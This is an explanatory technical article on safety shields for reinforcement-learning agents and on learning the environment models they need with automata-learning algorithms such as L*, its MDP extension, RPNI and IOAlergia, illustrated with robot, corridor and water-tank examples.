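# Safety shields built from environment models learned by automata learning

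## Shields and the environment models they need

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent picks an action, its environment changes in response, and a numerical reward scores the result. On a robot or in a water plant, some of the agent's errors do harm that outweighs the benefit of training it better. A shield is a second program that runs alongside the agent and blocks or replaces its actions when, according to a model of the environment, they risk breaking a safety rule. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems from mathematical models of them. Shields are attractive because they allow such proofs, but they need a model of the environment, and often nobody has one. Automata learning, a family of algorithms that reconstruct a finite-state model of a system from its observed behaviour, is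 one way to get it.

### Before the action or after it

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapts a technique for correcting the outputs of running software for use in reinforcement learning. It describes shields that act either before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield, which later papers call a "pre-shield" or "action masking", removes the unsafe actions at each step and gives the agent a list of those that remain. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe.

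The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield is mostly an engineering question. In their review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (*Communications of the ACM*), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out that several standard learning algorithms have variants that accept a list of forbidden actions. A pre-shield is easy to attach to these variants and leaves the final choice to the agent. Without such a variant, a post-shield is easier because it only overwrites unsafe actions, and it also works on an agent that has finished learning. But overwriting makes it unclear which action to credit with the reward, since the environment responds to an action the agent did not choose. They recommend crediting the action the environment received. Alshiekh and colleagues considered either punishing the rejected action or giving it the same reward as its replacement. They concluded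 that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training, because the agent's final policy may still contain unsafe choices.

Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shielded agents did better during training in every setting. In most experiments, though, their final policies behaved less safely than those of agents trained without a shield, even when the shielded agents received a penalty for each blocked action. An agent that a shield keeps out of danger gets little chance to learn to avoid it. The safety a shield provides is therefore a property of the agent and shield together.

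### The deterministic case: a game against the environment

The shield needs a safety specification, a rule that something bad never happens. Any run that breaks such a rule does so at some finite point, and no continuation can undo the violation. Designers usually write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, the level in a 100-litre water tank must always stay above 0 and below 100, and the controller must wait at least three seconds after opening or closing the inflow valve before changing it again. Standard software translates such a formula into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the run violates the rule.

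The other ingredient is a model of the environment. For the tank it holds only a few facts: between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, none while it is closed, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out. From these two machines the shield follows in four steps:

1. Form the product. Each state of the game pairs a state of the environment model with a state of the safety automaton, so a single state records both the situation and how the rule stands.
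2. Treat what happens next as a game. The controller picks an action, and the environment picks any response that the model permits.
3. Collect the dangerous states. Begin with the states that violate the rule. Add every state in which, whatever the controller does, the environment has a response that leads into the collection. Repeat until nothing new joins.
4. The remaining states form the winning region. In each of them the shield allows exactly those actions after which every permitted response stays inside the region.

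Step 3 takes time linear in the size of the game graph. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, with an inflow of up to 2 litres a second and possibly no outflow, so opening it at 94 could bring the level to 100. The tank would not overflow within the next second, but the shield blocks the action because the controller could no longer rule out a later overflow.

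Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield of this kind is correct (no run that fits the model violates the rule) and that it interferes as little as possible. They prove the second property by constructing, for every action the shield blocks, an environment that fits both the model and the history so far, and in which taking the action would carry a non-zero probability of a violation no matter how the agent behaved afterwards. The game used to build the shield counts a play as a win for the controller if the real environment makes a move that the model excludes, so the correctness proof does not cover that run.

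A game shield models chance only as moves by an opponent. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) treats the random inflow and outflow of the tank as actions of the environment player. The guarantee is then absolute, but an accident with a probability of one in a million counts the same as one with a probability of one half. In an environment where something can always go wrong, the shield may have no action left to allow.

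### The probabilistic case: safety values and a threshold

The usual model for such environments is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states $S$ with an initial state $s_0$, a set of actions $A$, and a function $P$ that gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action.

For example, a robot might cross gaps in a floor using a sensor that returns "floor", "edge" or "pit". From the starting tile, the action "left" takes it to a dry edge and "right" takes it to a wet one. The sensor returns "edge" at both. The action "back" always returns the robot safely to the starting tile. The action "go" either takes it across to a floor tile just like the first or drops it into the pit. The probability of falling is 0.02 from a dry edge and 0.30 from a wet one.

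Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, score each action by its safety value, the highest probability, in the given model, of staying safe for $h$ steps after taking it. Write $\eta(s,k)$ for the best achievable probability of staying safe for $k$ more steps from state $s$. It is 0 if $s$ is itself unsafe, it is 1 if $s$ is safe and $k=0$, and otherwise

$$\eta(s,k) = \max_{a}\sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\,\eta(s',k-1).$$

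The safety value of action $a$ is then

$$val(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\,\eta(s',h-1),$$

and $optval(s,h)$ is the largest such value among the actions available in $s$. The shield blocks $a$ if

$$val(s,a,h) < \lambda\cdot optval(s,h),$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With $h=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$ the robot is easy to work out. On both kinds of edge "back" has safety value 1, so the bar stands at 0.95. On a dry edge "go" has value 0.98 and the shield allows it. On a wet edge it has 0.70 and the shield blocks it.

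*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields of this type and gave the reason for a relative bar. In some states every action is risky, and an absolute bar would leave the agent with no allowed action, whereas a relative bar always allows at least the safest one. The paper's formula differs from the one above, however, because it allows an action if $\delta$ times its violation probability is at most the lowest violation probability of any available action. When some action is perfectly safe, that lowest value is 0, so any $\delta$ above 0 blocks every action that carries any risk. The robot could then never cross, even from a dry edge.

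More recent work often goes back to an absolute limit and adds a fallback. The 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues calls an action safe if the minimal probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps afterwards is at most $\varepsilon$; if no action qualifies, the shield resorts to a fixed manoeuvre such as braking or landing, or to the safest action only. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allow, in that situation, all actions within a margin $\kappa$ of the safest one. On the robot the rules come out like this:

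| Rule | "go" on a dry edge | "go" on a wet edge |
|---|---|---|
| Safety game | blocks | blocks |
| Ratio of violation probabilities, any $\delta>0$ | blocks | blocks |
| Ratio of safety values, $\lambda=0.95$ | allows | blocks |
| Absolute risk limit, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | allows | blocks |

The last two rules agree here only because "back" is perfectly safe. If the robot were in a state where its best action had a safety value of 0.60, the relative rule would allow any action with a value of at least 0.57, which means up to a 43% chance of falling. The absolute rule would allow none of the actions, so the shield would use that rule's fallback.

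None of these probabilistic rules bounds the risk of a whole run, even when the model is exactly right, because each decision looks ahead from the current state and ignores the risk already taken. The shield never blocks a robot that always turns left and crosses, yet after 35 crossings the robot has fallen at least once with probability $1-0.98^{35}$, or about 51%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out more generally that local threshold shields of this type guarantee no bound on overall safety. They also prove that a shield for probabilistic safety, unlike a game shield for absolute safety, cannot be both safe and minimally interfering. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with one harmless and one fatal action, and the safety requirement allows death with probability at most 0.5. An agent that would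 take the fatal action only in the left room satisfies the requirement, as does one that would take it only in the right room, but an agent that would take it in both dies for certain. The shield observes only one room and cannot find out what the agent would have done in the other, so to exclude the third agent it must also interfere with one of the first two.

The review argues that ignoring past risk is still the better compromise, because controllers that remember it tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they penalize the agent for risks that turned out well. Heck and colleagues instead build history-dependent shields that keep a global bound and grow more permissive as they process more logged histories. They say the main weakness is that a permissive shield can need a very large log.

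The finite horizon $h$ is also a compromise. Over an unlimited future, an event that keeps a small chance of happening at every step will eventually happen, so an unlimited horizon makes a probabilistic shield almost as strict as one based on the game. A short horizon can let the agent reach a state where every option is bad. In their work on online shielding, Könighofer and colleagues advise a horizon longer than the number of steps between successive decisions. For the robot, $h=1$ is enough because it can always step back from an edge, but it would not be enough on a one-way ramp towards the pit.

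### Who supplies the model

These calculations assume that $P$, or the game graph, is known. Alshiekh and colleagues formally assume that a model exists, and they require it to be an abstraction, an automaton that accepts every trace the real environment can produce. A trace is the sequence of alternating observations and actions recorded in one run. If the abstraction also includes behaviour that never occurs in reality, the shield becomes stricter than necessary but stays correct, so a designer who is unsure whether some behaviour can occur can safely include it. Probabilistic shields have no such built-in safe option, because the safety value depends on the transition probabilities themselves, and an error in estimating them can block useful actions or allow dangerous ones, depending on its direction.

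Designers can easily meet these demands in games and simulators. The review reports two demonstrations with a simulated delivery drone in a grid of buildings. In one, the shield modelled a second drone as an adversary trying to cause a collision, and the shielded agent never violated safety and learned its task in a fraction of the time. The other added wind that displaced the drone with a probability of 5%, and used a horizon of 20 steps. Lower risk limits led to fewer crashes, and agents with a limit of 0.03 or 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than either an unshielded agent or one that could take no risk. These are good results for shielding, but the people who wrote the model had also designed the grid. The review also notes that shields can now handle environments with billions of states and have begun to appear in robotics and autonomous driving. The first open problem it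 lists is how to obtain a reliable model of the world.

The assumption fails outside a simulator. A designer may leave out something that matters, or nobody may have measured the friction of a floor. A vision system may also mislabel an object, which no shield can correct. Tappler and colleagues say that a complete and accurate model is rarely available. In August 2026, Brorholt and colleagues still gave the lack of such a model as the reason probabilistic shielding does not apply to typical reinforcement-learning problems.

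Two things make this problem easier. First, the shield needs only the safety-relevant part of the environment. Jansen and colleagues left rewards out of their safety model, which in their experiments was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than a full model. Second, partial knowledge helps. Jansen and colleagues knew the map on which their agents moved and estimated only the other agents' behavior, by counting how often each took which turn. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, and they estimate all the probabilities as intervals from the agent's own experience. If the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30% and the application tolerates 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. The cautious shield errs on the side of safety, somewhat as the deterministic abstraction does. Automata learning addresses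 the harder case in which the designer does not know the transition graph or even the number of states.

### Models that an algorithm can learn from traces

The designer still has to choose an observation function, which maps each full state of the environment to its safety-relevant features. In the gridworlds of Tappler and colleagues, which are small maps of tiles with pits and slippery ground, the function takes the agent's coordinates and returns the type of terrain and the directions in which a neighbouring tile is a pit. The robot's observation function returns "floor", "edge" or "pit". With a moisture sensor, it could return "wet edge" and "dry edge". Without one, wet and dry edges have to be distinguished using the rest of the trace.

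A deterministic labelled MDP is an MDP in which every state is labelled with an observation, and the current state, the action and the next observation determine the next state. Formally, if $P(s,a)(s')>0$ and $P(s,a)(s'')>0$, then $s'=s''$ or the labels of $s'$ and $s''$ differ. Two states may share a label as long as no action in any one state can lead to both. The robot's world can be modelled this way with four states: the floor tile, the dry edge, the wet edge and the pit. Both edges are labelled "edge", but the shield can tell them apart at run time by following the trace, because "left" and then "edge" means dry, while "right" and then "edge" means wet. If a hidden coin toss decided which edge the robot reached after the same action, the shield could not tell them apart from the trace, and the best model of this class would have a single edge state with a risk of 0.16.

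A Mealy machine is a simpler model, a finite automaton in which each state and input determine exactly one output and one next state. It suits environments without unobserved randomness. Waga and colleagues use one for the water tank, where recording the inflow and outflow as part of the input leaves no randomness. In the robot example, the same actions, "left" and then "go", end on the floor in one run and in the pit in another, and no Mealy machine can reproduce both. A designer could record each slip as a move of the environment, but a shield based on a game on that machine would block "go" on both dry and wet edges, since a slip is possible on either.

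Algorithms for learning either kind of model can be active or passive. An active learner chooses which action sequences to run on the environment, usually resetting it before each one, as L* and its descendants do. A passive learner works from a fixed set of traces, as RPNI does for Mealy machines and IOAlergia does for deterministic labelled MDPs. Active learning can target the situations the learner is unsure about, but for the robot that means repeatedly running "right" and then "go", and three in ten of those runs end in the pit. Passive learning can use whatever the agent has already done, but if the agent seldom turned right, the traces will contain little evidence that the wet edge is dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues object to gathering the data before building the shield, because the agent is unprotected in the meantime. Tappler and colleagues alternate between the two, learning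 a new model and building a new shield after every batch of training episodes, although their initial shield allows every action, so the agent is still unprotected at first.

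## Learning a model by queries: L* and its extension to Markov decision processes

Most active learners derive from L*, which Angluin (1987) presented in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*. L* was designed for deterministic finite automata, which read a string of symbols and either accept or reject it. The learner tries to identify an unknown automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the automaton accepts a particular string. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete candidate automaton, called the hypothesis. The teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a string that one of the two automata accepts and the other rejects.

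Researchers later extended L* to Mealy machines, where output queries replace membership queries. In an output query, the learner resets the system, runs a sequence of actions and records the outputs. L* uses these outputs to identify states it never observes directly, because two action sequences lead to the same state exactly when every continuation gives the same outputs after both. Since L* cannot try every continuation, it starts with a short list and adds to it whenever the list fails to distinguish different states.

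### The observation table

Suppose a robot stands at the start of a three-tile corridor that ends in a pit. The action "go" moves it one tile towards the pit, and "back" moves it one tile away or, at the start, leaves it in place. The sensor returns only "floor" or "pit". Nothing is random, and a robot that falls into the pit stays there. The smallest correct Mealy machine has four states, one for each tile and one for the pit, but the learner starts with only the names of the two actions.

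L* records its experiments in an observation table. Each row stands for an action sequence that the learner runs first, and each column for a continuation that it runs afterwards. The cell holds the last output. The upper part of the table contains sequences that stand for states, and the lower part contains every extension of an upper sequence by one action. At first the upper part has only the empty sequence, and the columns are the single actions. The algorithm then works as follows:

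1. Fill the empty cells with output queries.
2. Check that the table is closed, meaning that every lower row equals some upper row. A lower row without a match is a new state, so move it to the upper part, add its extensions below and return to step 1.
3. Check that the table is consistent, meaning that two equal upper rows stay equal after any further action. If the same action leads from them to rows that differ in some column, add a new column made of that action followed by the old column, and return to step 1.
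4. Build the hypothesis. Each distinct upper row is a state, the row of the empty sequence is the starting state, and an action leads from each row to the row of the extended sequence.
5. Pose an equivalence query. If it returns a counterexample, add the sequences that lead up to its last action to the upper part and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

In the corridor, the rows for the empty sequence, "go" and "back" are identical at first, with "floor" in both columns. The table is closed and consistent, and the hypothesis has a single state in which every action returns "floor". A shield built from this model would never block any action. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "go go go", which ends in the pit.

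The learner now adds "go" and "go go" to the upper part. The lower row "go go go" has "pit" in both columns and matches nothing above, so it moves up as well. The table is also inconsistent, because the rows of the empty sequence and of "go" are equal, but one more "go" leads to rows that differ. Step 3 therefore adds the column "go go", which gives the final table:

| Run first | then "go" | then "back" | then "go go" |
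|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | floor | floor | floor |
| go | floor | floor | pit |
| go go | pit | floor | pit |
| go go go | pit | pit | pit |
| *Extensions:* back | floor | floor | floor |
| go back | floor | floor | floor |
| go go back | floor | floor | pit |
| go go go go | pit | pit | pit |
| go go go back | pit | pit | pit |

The upper part has four different rows, and the hypothesis built from them is the true machine. Filling the table takes 23 different runs, and the robot falls into the pit in ten of them. In eight of those ten, the robot takes more actions after the fall. A designer who knows that nothing after a fall matters can fill in the cells for those eight runs without executing them, so the robot falls twice.

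Upper rows that differ correspond to different states of the real machine, so the table never contains more states than the machine. Every counterexample adds at least one state, so the process must end. The best known bounds are $O(kn^2 + n\log m)$ output queries and at most $n-1$ rejected hypotheses, where $k$ is the number of actions, $n$ the number of states and $m$ the length of the longest counterexample. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) lists several algorithms that reach this query bound. The first term comes from matching the target of each of the $kn$ transitions against up to $n$ candidate states. The second comes from searching for the point where each counterexample departs from the hypothesis. Angluin's original version needed a number of queries proportional to $m$ for that search, which Rivest and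 Schapire reduced to $\log m$ with a binary search.

L#, which Vaandrager and colleagues introduce in that paper, replaces the table with a tree of all the runs so far. Two nodes of the tree are "apart" if the learner has run the same action sequence from both and obtained different outputs. In the corridor, the starting node and the node after "go" are apart because "go go" ends on the floor from one and in the pit from the other. To find out which known state a new node represents, L# picks two remaining candidates and runs the sequence that separates them. The output rules out at least one of them. L* fills every column for every row, even where the answer can no longer change anything.

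The worst-case bound stays the same, but learning real models takes far fewer queries. On benchmark models of bank cards and network protocols, L# needed between $kn$ and $4kn$ output queries. For the largest, with 66 states and 13 inputs, that is 858 to 3,432 queries, compared with about 57,000 for $kn^2$. The prototype handled models with hundreds of states but failed on an industrial model with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, for which the tree would have needed about 25 million nodes.

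### Testing in place of the equivalence query

The corridor example left out where the counterexample came from. A real environment has no teacher who can confirm a hypothesis, so the learner usually tests it by running further action sequences and comparing the outputs with those the hypothesis predicts. A mismatch is a counterexample. If no test produces one, learning stops, and the designer has to decide how much to trust the hypothesis on that evidence.

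Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, gave a rule for tests drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution over sequences. For the $i$-th hypothesis the learner runs at least

$$q_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

tests, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the designer will accept and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of ending up with something worse. The formula is easy to derive. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sequences passes $q$ tests with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^q \le e^{-\varepsilon q}$. For $q=q_i$ that is $\delta/2^i$, and the sum of these probabilities over all hypotheses is at most $\delta$. The term $i\ln 2$ is there because each new hypothesis is another chance to accept a bad model.

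With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the rule requires 369 tests for the first hypothesis and 647 for the fifth, or 2,540 for the first five together. These numbers don't depend on the size of the environment, so the rule needs few tests per hypothesis even when the environment is large. But $\varepsilon$ is an error rate over the distribution of the tests. Suppose the corridor were longer, so that the robot fell only after ten consecutive "go" actions, and each test consisted of ten random actions. Only one test in 1,024 would reach the pit. The hypothesis that the robot never falls would then meet the 1% standard, and it would pass all 369 tests with about 70% probability.

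Conformance testing methods, such as the classic W-method, instead derive a test suite from the hypothesis. The suite is complete up to a chosen number $e$ of extra states, meaning that if the real machine has at most $e$ more states than the hypothesis and passes every test, the two are equivalent. The tests drive the system into each known state, try every action sequence up to length $e+1$ from there, and then run sequences that tell the known states apart. With $k$ actions, the number of tests grows in proportion to $k^{e+1}$.

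For the one-state hypothesis of the three-tile corridor, a suite with $e=1$ has four runs of two actions each. All of them stay on the floor, so the wrong model passes. The guarantee still holds, because this suite covers only machines with at most two states and the corridor has four. With $e=3$ the suite has 16 runs of four actions, and some of them reach the pit. With 13 inputs, as in the largest benchmark model of Vaandrager and colleagues, each known state has 169 longest sequences to try for $e=1$, 28,561 for $e=3$ and about 1.8 trillion for $e=10$. In their experiments they set the testing tool to look for ten extra states, but they let it draw the tests at random and note that the resulting equivalence queries are only approximate.

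The random rule works without a guess about the number of states in the environment, but it can miss errors on sequences that the tests rarely include. A complete suite catches those errors if the guess is right, but the learner cannot check the guess.

Testing also takes most of the effort. When Vaandrager and colleagues counted only the learning phase, the algorithms they compared differed clearly, but when they included the tests, the results were all very close. They also report a study by Aslam and colleagues of 202 software components at ASML, a maker of chip-manufacturing machines. Learning succeeded for 134 components within the time limit, and Aslam and colleagues identified hypothesis testing as the bottleneck.

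### Distributions instead of outputs

Each cell of the L* table holds one output, so L* fails in environments where actions have random outcomes, such as the robot world with wet and dry edges. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019) solved this in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* by storing a probability distribution in each cell. They published a longer journal version under the same title in 2021.

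For MDPs, the rows of the table are traces of actions and observations, because the actions alone no longer determine the state. The columns are continuations that begin and end with an action. An output-distribution query takes a trace and a continuation and returns the probability of each possible next observation, or "undefined" if the combination can never occur. Two traces are equivalent if they end in the same observation and every continuation gives the same distribution after both. The 2019 paper proves that the smallest deterministic labelled MDP for an environment has exactly one state for each class of equivalent traces that can occur.

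For the robot, the traces "floor, left, edge" and "floor, right, edge" both end in the observation "edge". In the column "go", the first trace's row has 0.98 for "floor" and 0.02 for "pit", while the second's has 0.70 for "floor" and 0.30 for "pit". Because the rows differ, the table has two edge states.

The exact version of the algorithm follows the five steps above with these new cells. It assumes a teacher who knows every probability and can answer equivalence queries perfectly. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues prove that, with such a teacher, the algorithm terminates and returns the smallest correct MDP. Nobody has such a teacher for an unknown environment, but the proof partly applies to a second version that estimates the distributions by repeated sampling.

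The sampling version needs only two operations on the environment: a reset to the initial state and a step that performs one action and returns the observation. Its cells contain counts instead of probabilities. Because counts fluctuate, two cells of the same state will almost never match exactly, so the learner compares them with a statistical test. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the total counts in two cells, and let $r_1(o)$ and $r_2(o)$ be the share of each total that falls on observation $o$. The cells count as different if, for some $o$,

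$$|r_1(o)-r_2(o)| > c_\alpha\left(n_1^{-1/2}+n_2^{-1/2}\right) \quad\text{with}\quad c_\alpha=\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strictness of the test. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues used $\alpha=0.05$ in their experiments. The rates of falling from the two edges differ by 0.28, and the right-hand side drops below 0.28 once the robot has tried "go" 95 times on each edge. By then it has fallen from the wet edge about 28 times. If the wet edge had a fall rate of only 0.07, the test would need nearly 3,000 attempts on each. A cruder criterion can separate the edges sooner, because the learner also treats two sufficiently filled cells as different when one contains an observation that the other lacks, such as a fall.

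Two rows are compatible if they pass the test in every column and end in the same observation. Unlike equality, compatibility is not transitive. After 95 attempts each, an edge with an observed fall rate of 0.15 would be compatible both with one at 0.02 and with one at 0.30, although those two are not compatible with each other. The algorithm therefore uses a heuristic to group traces. It takes the trace with the most observations as the representative of a state, groups all compatible traces with it, and repeats this with the remaining traces.

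Three further changes deal with the lack of data:

- If the learner has tried an action too rarely in some state, the hypothesis sends that action to an artificial state named "chaos". Nothing in the algorithm concerns shields, but a designer could mark chaos as unsafe, and the shield would then block actions for which there is too little evidence.
- A "refine" query collects more samples where they are scarce. It builds a tree of rarely seen traces and chooses actions that stay inside the tree. The learner can only choose the actions, so it may need many attempts before the environment produces the observations it wants.
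- The equivalence query becomes a mixture of testing and checking old data. The tests head for randomly chosen states of the hypothesis, interspersed with random actions, and look for observations that the hypothesis excludes. The learner also compares all the traces it has stored with the hypothesis, using the same statistical test.

The learner may go on sampling even when it finds no counterexample. It stops after a maximum number of rounds, or earlier if a minimum number has passed, chaos is unreachable and nearly all rows (99% in most of the experiments) are compatible with only one representative. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues prove that the learned MDP becomes correct as the data grow without bound. In their experiments, the algorithm learned more accurate models than IOAlergia did from about as much data. A follow-up, *Active model learning of stochastic reactive systems* (2021),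 improves the algorithm's efficiency and extends it to stochastic Mealy machines, which attach observations to transitions instead of states.

### What a shield designer has to provide

Each query starts with a reset, and the sampling version needs a great many resets. In the experiments of Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, a gridworld with 35 states took 391,530 traces and one with 72 states took 515,950. A simulated slot machine with 109 states took about 1.6 million under a loose stopping rule and 7.5 million under a strict one. Although larger, a model of a consensus protocol with 272 states needed only 98,064 traces, partly because its many different observations make its states easier to tell apart. If a physical robot needed ten seconds for each run and reset, learning the smaller gridworld would take about 45 days. Some learning algorithms work without resets. Vaandrager and colleagues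 cite one by Groz and colleagues for deterministic systems, which performs about as well as an L* descendant on average, but its performance varies greatly between models of similar size and structure.

The learner must also be free to try any action at any time. The definition of an MDP in both versions of the paper excludes environments in which an input is sometimes unavailable. For the robot, a designer can meet this condition by making "go" do nothing in the middle of a floor tile. A harder problem is that some of the sequences L* needs are dangerous. Running the queries under a provisional shield would prevent accidents, but it would leave the cells for the blocked actions empty, and a better shield would need the data in those cells. The designer therefore needs either a simulator or an environment in which accidents do little harm.

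A shield needs an explicit graph with probabilities, which a simulator doesn't provide. A simulator only computes the next state from the current one, and its full state space is often far too large to analyse. L* can extract the graph from the simulator by using the observation function. The learned graph models the simulator, so wherever the simulator differs from the real environment, the shield will be wrong in the same way.

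Tappler and colleagues, who built shields from passively learned MDPs in 2022, mention the L* algorithm for MDPs as a possible basis for reinforcement learning and shielding. A single search of arXiv for papers from 2023 onwards found no shield built on a model learned with L*, though one may still exist. The closest match, *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023), describes how to learn MDPs actively to check black-box systems.

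Recent work on shields obtains its models in other ways. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sampled transitions to learn a robust MDP, in which the transition probabilities are uncertain within limits. The transition graph need not be known, but if it isn't, the designer has to supply a minimum value for the transition probabilities. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a tool for systems with continuous dynamics, divides the state space into cells, uses simulation to estimate how the system moves between them, and solves a safety game on the result. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the user to write the model in the input language of PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic systems. All three start from states that are already defined, so they have less need for L*, which is particularly good at finding states that the observations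 do not show.

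## Learning a model from recorded traces: RPNI and IOAlergia

A passive learner infers hidden states from recorded traces. It needs no resets and runs no dangerous experiments, but if the traces lack a continuation that would distinguish two states, it has to decide whether they are the same without that evidence. RPNI and IOAlergia both start from a model that reproduces the traces exactly, then merge its states as long as the result is compatible with the data. Each merge is a guess that two states are equivalent, and a shield built on the model depends on those guesses being correct.

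### The prefix tree and the order of merging

Take again the three-tile corridor that ends in a pit, and suppose the log holds three runs:

- "go, go, go" returned floor, floor, pit.
- "go, back, go" returned floor every time.
- "go, go, back" returned floor every time.

The learner first arranges the runs in a prefix tree. The root represents the start, and every other node represents a sequence of actions that begins at least one run. Runs share a path until their actions differ. In this example, the tree has seven nodes. It models the log correctly but is useless for a shield because it contains nothing about runs longer than three actions.

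Merging two nodes means treating them as one state. Because the model must be deterministic, one merge can force others, which is called folding. If both nodes have a recorded "go" with the same output, the two nodes that follow must also be one state, and so on down the tree.

Most algorithms choose the pairs to merge with a colouring scheme, which von Berg and Aichernig (2025) describe in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, a paper on an open-source library that includes both algorithms:

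1. Colour the root red. Red nodes are finished states of the model.
2. Colour blue every other node that is one step away from a red node.
3. Take the first blue node, with shorter sequences before longer ones and alphabetical order within a length. Try to merge it with the red nodes.
4. If a merge is possible, carry it out and fold the successors. If no red node fits, colour the blue node red.
5. Return to step 2 until no blue nodes remain.

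The colours save work because the learner never compares two nodes deep in the tree. They also make the learner settle the states near the root first, where the log usually has the most data.

### RPNI merges unless the data contradict it

RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), which Oncina and García presented in the early 1990s, accepts any state merge that keeps the model deterministic and consistent with the log. In the version for Mealy machines, a merge is inconsistent if it would require the same action to give two different outputs in one state.

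In the corridor, the learner first tries to merge the node "go" with the root. Folding then puts "go, go" into the same state, but the action "go" returned "pit" from "go, go" and "floor" from the root, so the merge fails and "go" turns red. The learner next merges "go, back" with the root, because its only recorded continuation is "go" with output "floor", which matches the root. In the resulting model, "back" correctly leads from the second tile to the first. The node "go, go" contradicts both red nodes, so it becomes the third state.

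That leaves "go, go, back" and "go, go, go", which have no recorded continuations. Nothing in the log can contradict merging them, so RPNI joins both to the first red node, the root. This is harmless for "go, go, go", because the run has already broken the safety rule, but after "go, go, back" the robot is on the second tile and the model wrongly puts it on the first. A shield built from this model would allow two more "go" actions, and the second would drop the robot into the pit. Only after this fall would the log contain the run that corrects the model.

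A wrong merge can also make the shield too strict, and the error may then persist. Suppose the robot starts on the last tile before the pit, and the log contains only two runs, "go" with output "pit" and "back" with output "floor". RPNI merges the node "back" with the root. In the model, stepping back leaves the robot directly in front of the pit, so the shield blocks "go" everywhere. Only a run with "back" and then "go" could show that the merge is wrong, and the shield prevents that run.

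Some of these mistakes come from taking the first possible merge. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) notes that RPNI does not fully fix the order of merges and that later variants choose it more carefully. The best known is evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), which scores every possible merge by the number of node pairs it joins without a contradiction and carries out the highest-scoring one. According to *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (2025), EDSM won the Abbadingo competition for learning finite automata. In the corridor, merging "go, back" with the root scores two, because the fold joins a second pair. Merging "go, go, back" scores one whichever red node it joins, so EDSM would have no better basis for that decision than RPNI.

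Computation rarely limits learning from traces. Von Berg and Aichernig learned automata with well over a thousand states from several hundred thousand traces in a few minutes on an ordinary laptop.

### A variant that asks for evidence

Waga and colleagues rebuild their shield repeatedly during training, so at first they have very little data. They found that plain RPNI often made safe actions look unsafe at that stage, as in the example with the blocked "go". Their variant requires evidence for each merge, rather than allowing any merge the log doesn't contradict. Two nodes may merge only if the log contains the same continuation after both, with the same actions and outputs, and that continuation is longer than a threshold called MinDepth. EDSM instead uses such evidence to rank merges.

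The threshold adapts to the length of the training episodes. With $L_{max}$ for the longest permitted episode and $\bar L$ for the mean length so far, their definition comes to

$$\text{MinDepth} = \min\left(\frac{\lceil L_{max}-\bar L\,\rceil}{\bar L},\ 5\right).$$

In Waga and colleagues' self-driving benchmark, an episode lasts at most 45 steps and ends early if the car hits a wall. When the car crashes after 5 steps on average, the formula gives a threshold of 8, which the cap reduces to 5. The threshold falls to 2 at a mean of 15 steps and to 0 when every episode runs to the end, so the algorithm merges states more readily as the agent improves. The formula is based on the assumption that short episodes are a sign of ignorance, but in a task that the agent can finish quickly, they could equally be a sign of success. Waga and colleagues leave a closer study of the threshold to future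 work.

Refusing merges leaves more states in which some actions have never been tried. The standard shield construction would block such actions, because the model has no transition that keeps the run safe. Waga and colleagues instead send every missing transition to an extra state that counts as safe. The shield still blocks an action if one response of the environment to it is missing and another leads to a violation.

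The variant works as intended for the robot that starts next to the pit. The node "back" has no continuation and stays a separate state, so the shield lets the robot try "go" there. The variant does not help the robot that starts at the far end. The node "go, go, back" also stays separate, and every action after it is unknown and therefore allowed, so the robot can still walk into the pit. The variant removes unfounded prohibitions but generalises less from the accidents in the log.

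### Chance as a move of the environment

RPNI for Mealy machines needs a log in which the same input sequence always gives the same outputs, so Waga and colleagues include the water tank's random inflow and outflow in the input. In the prefix tree, "open, with 2 litres in and 0 out" and "open, with 1 litre in and 1 out" are then on different branches.

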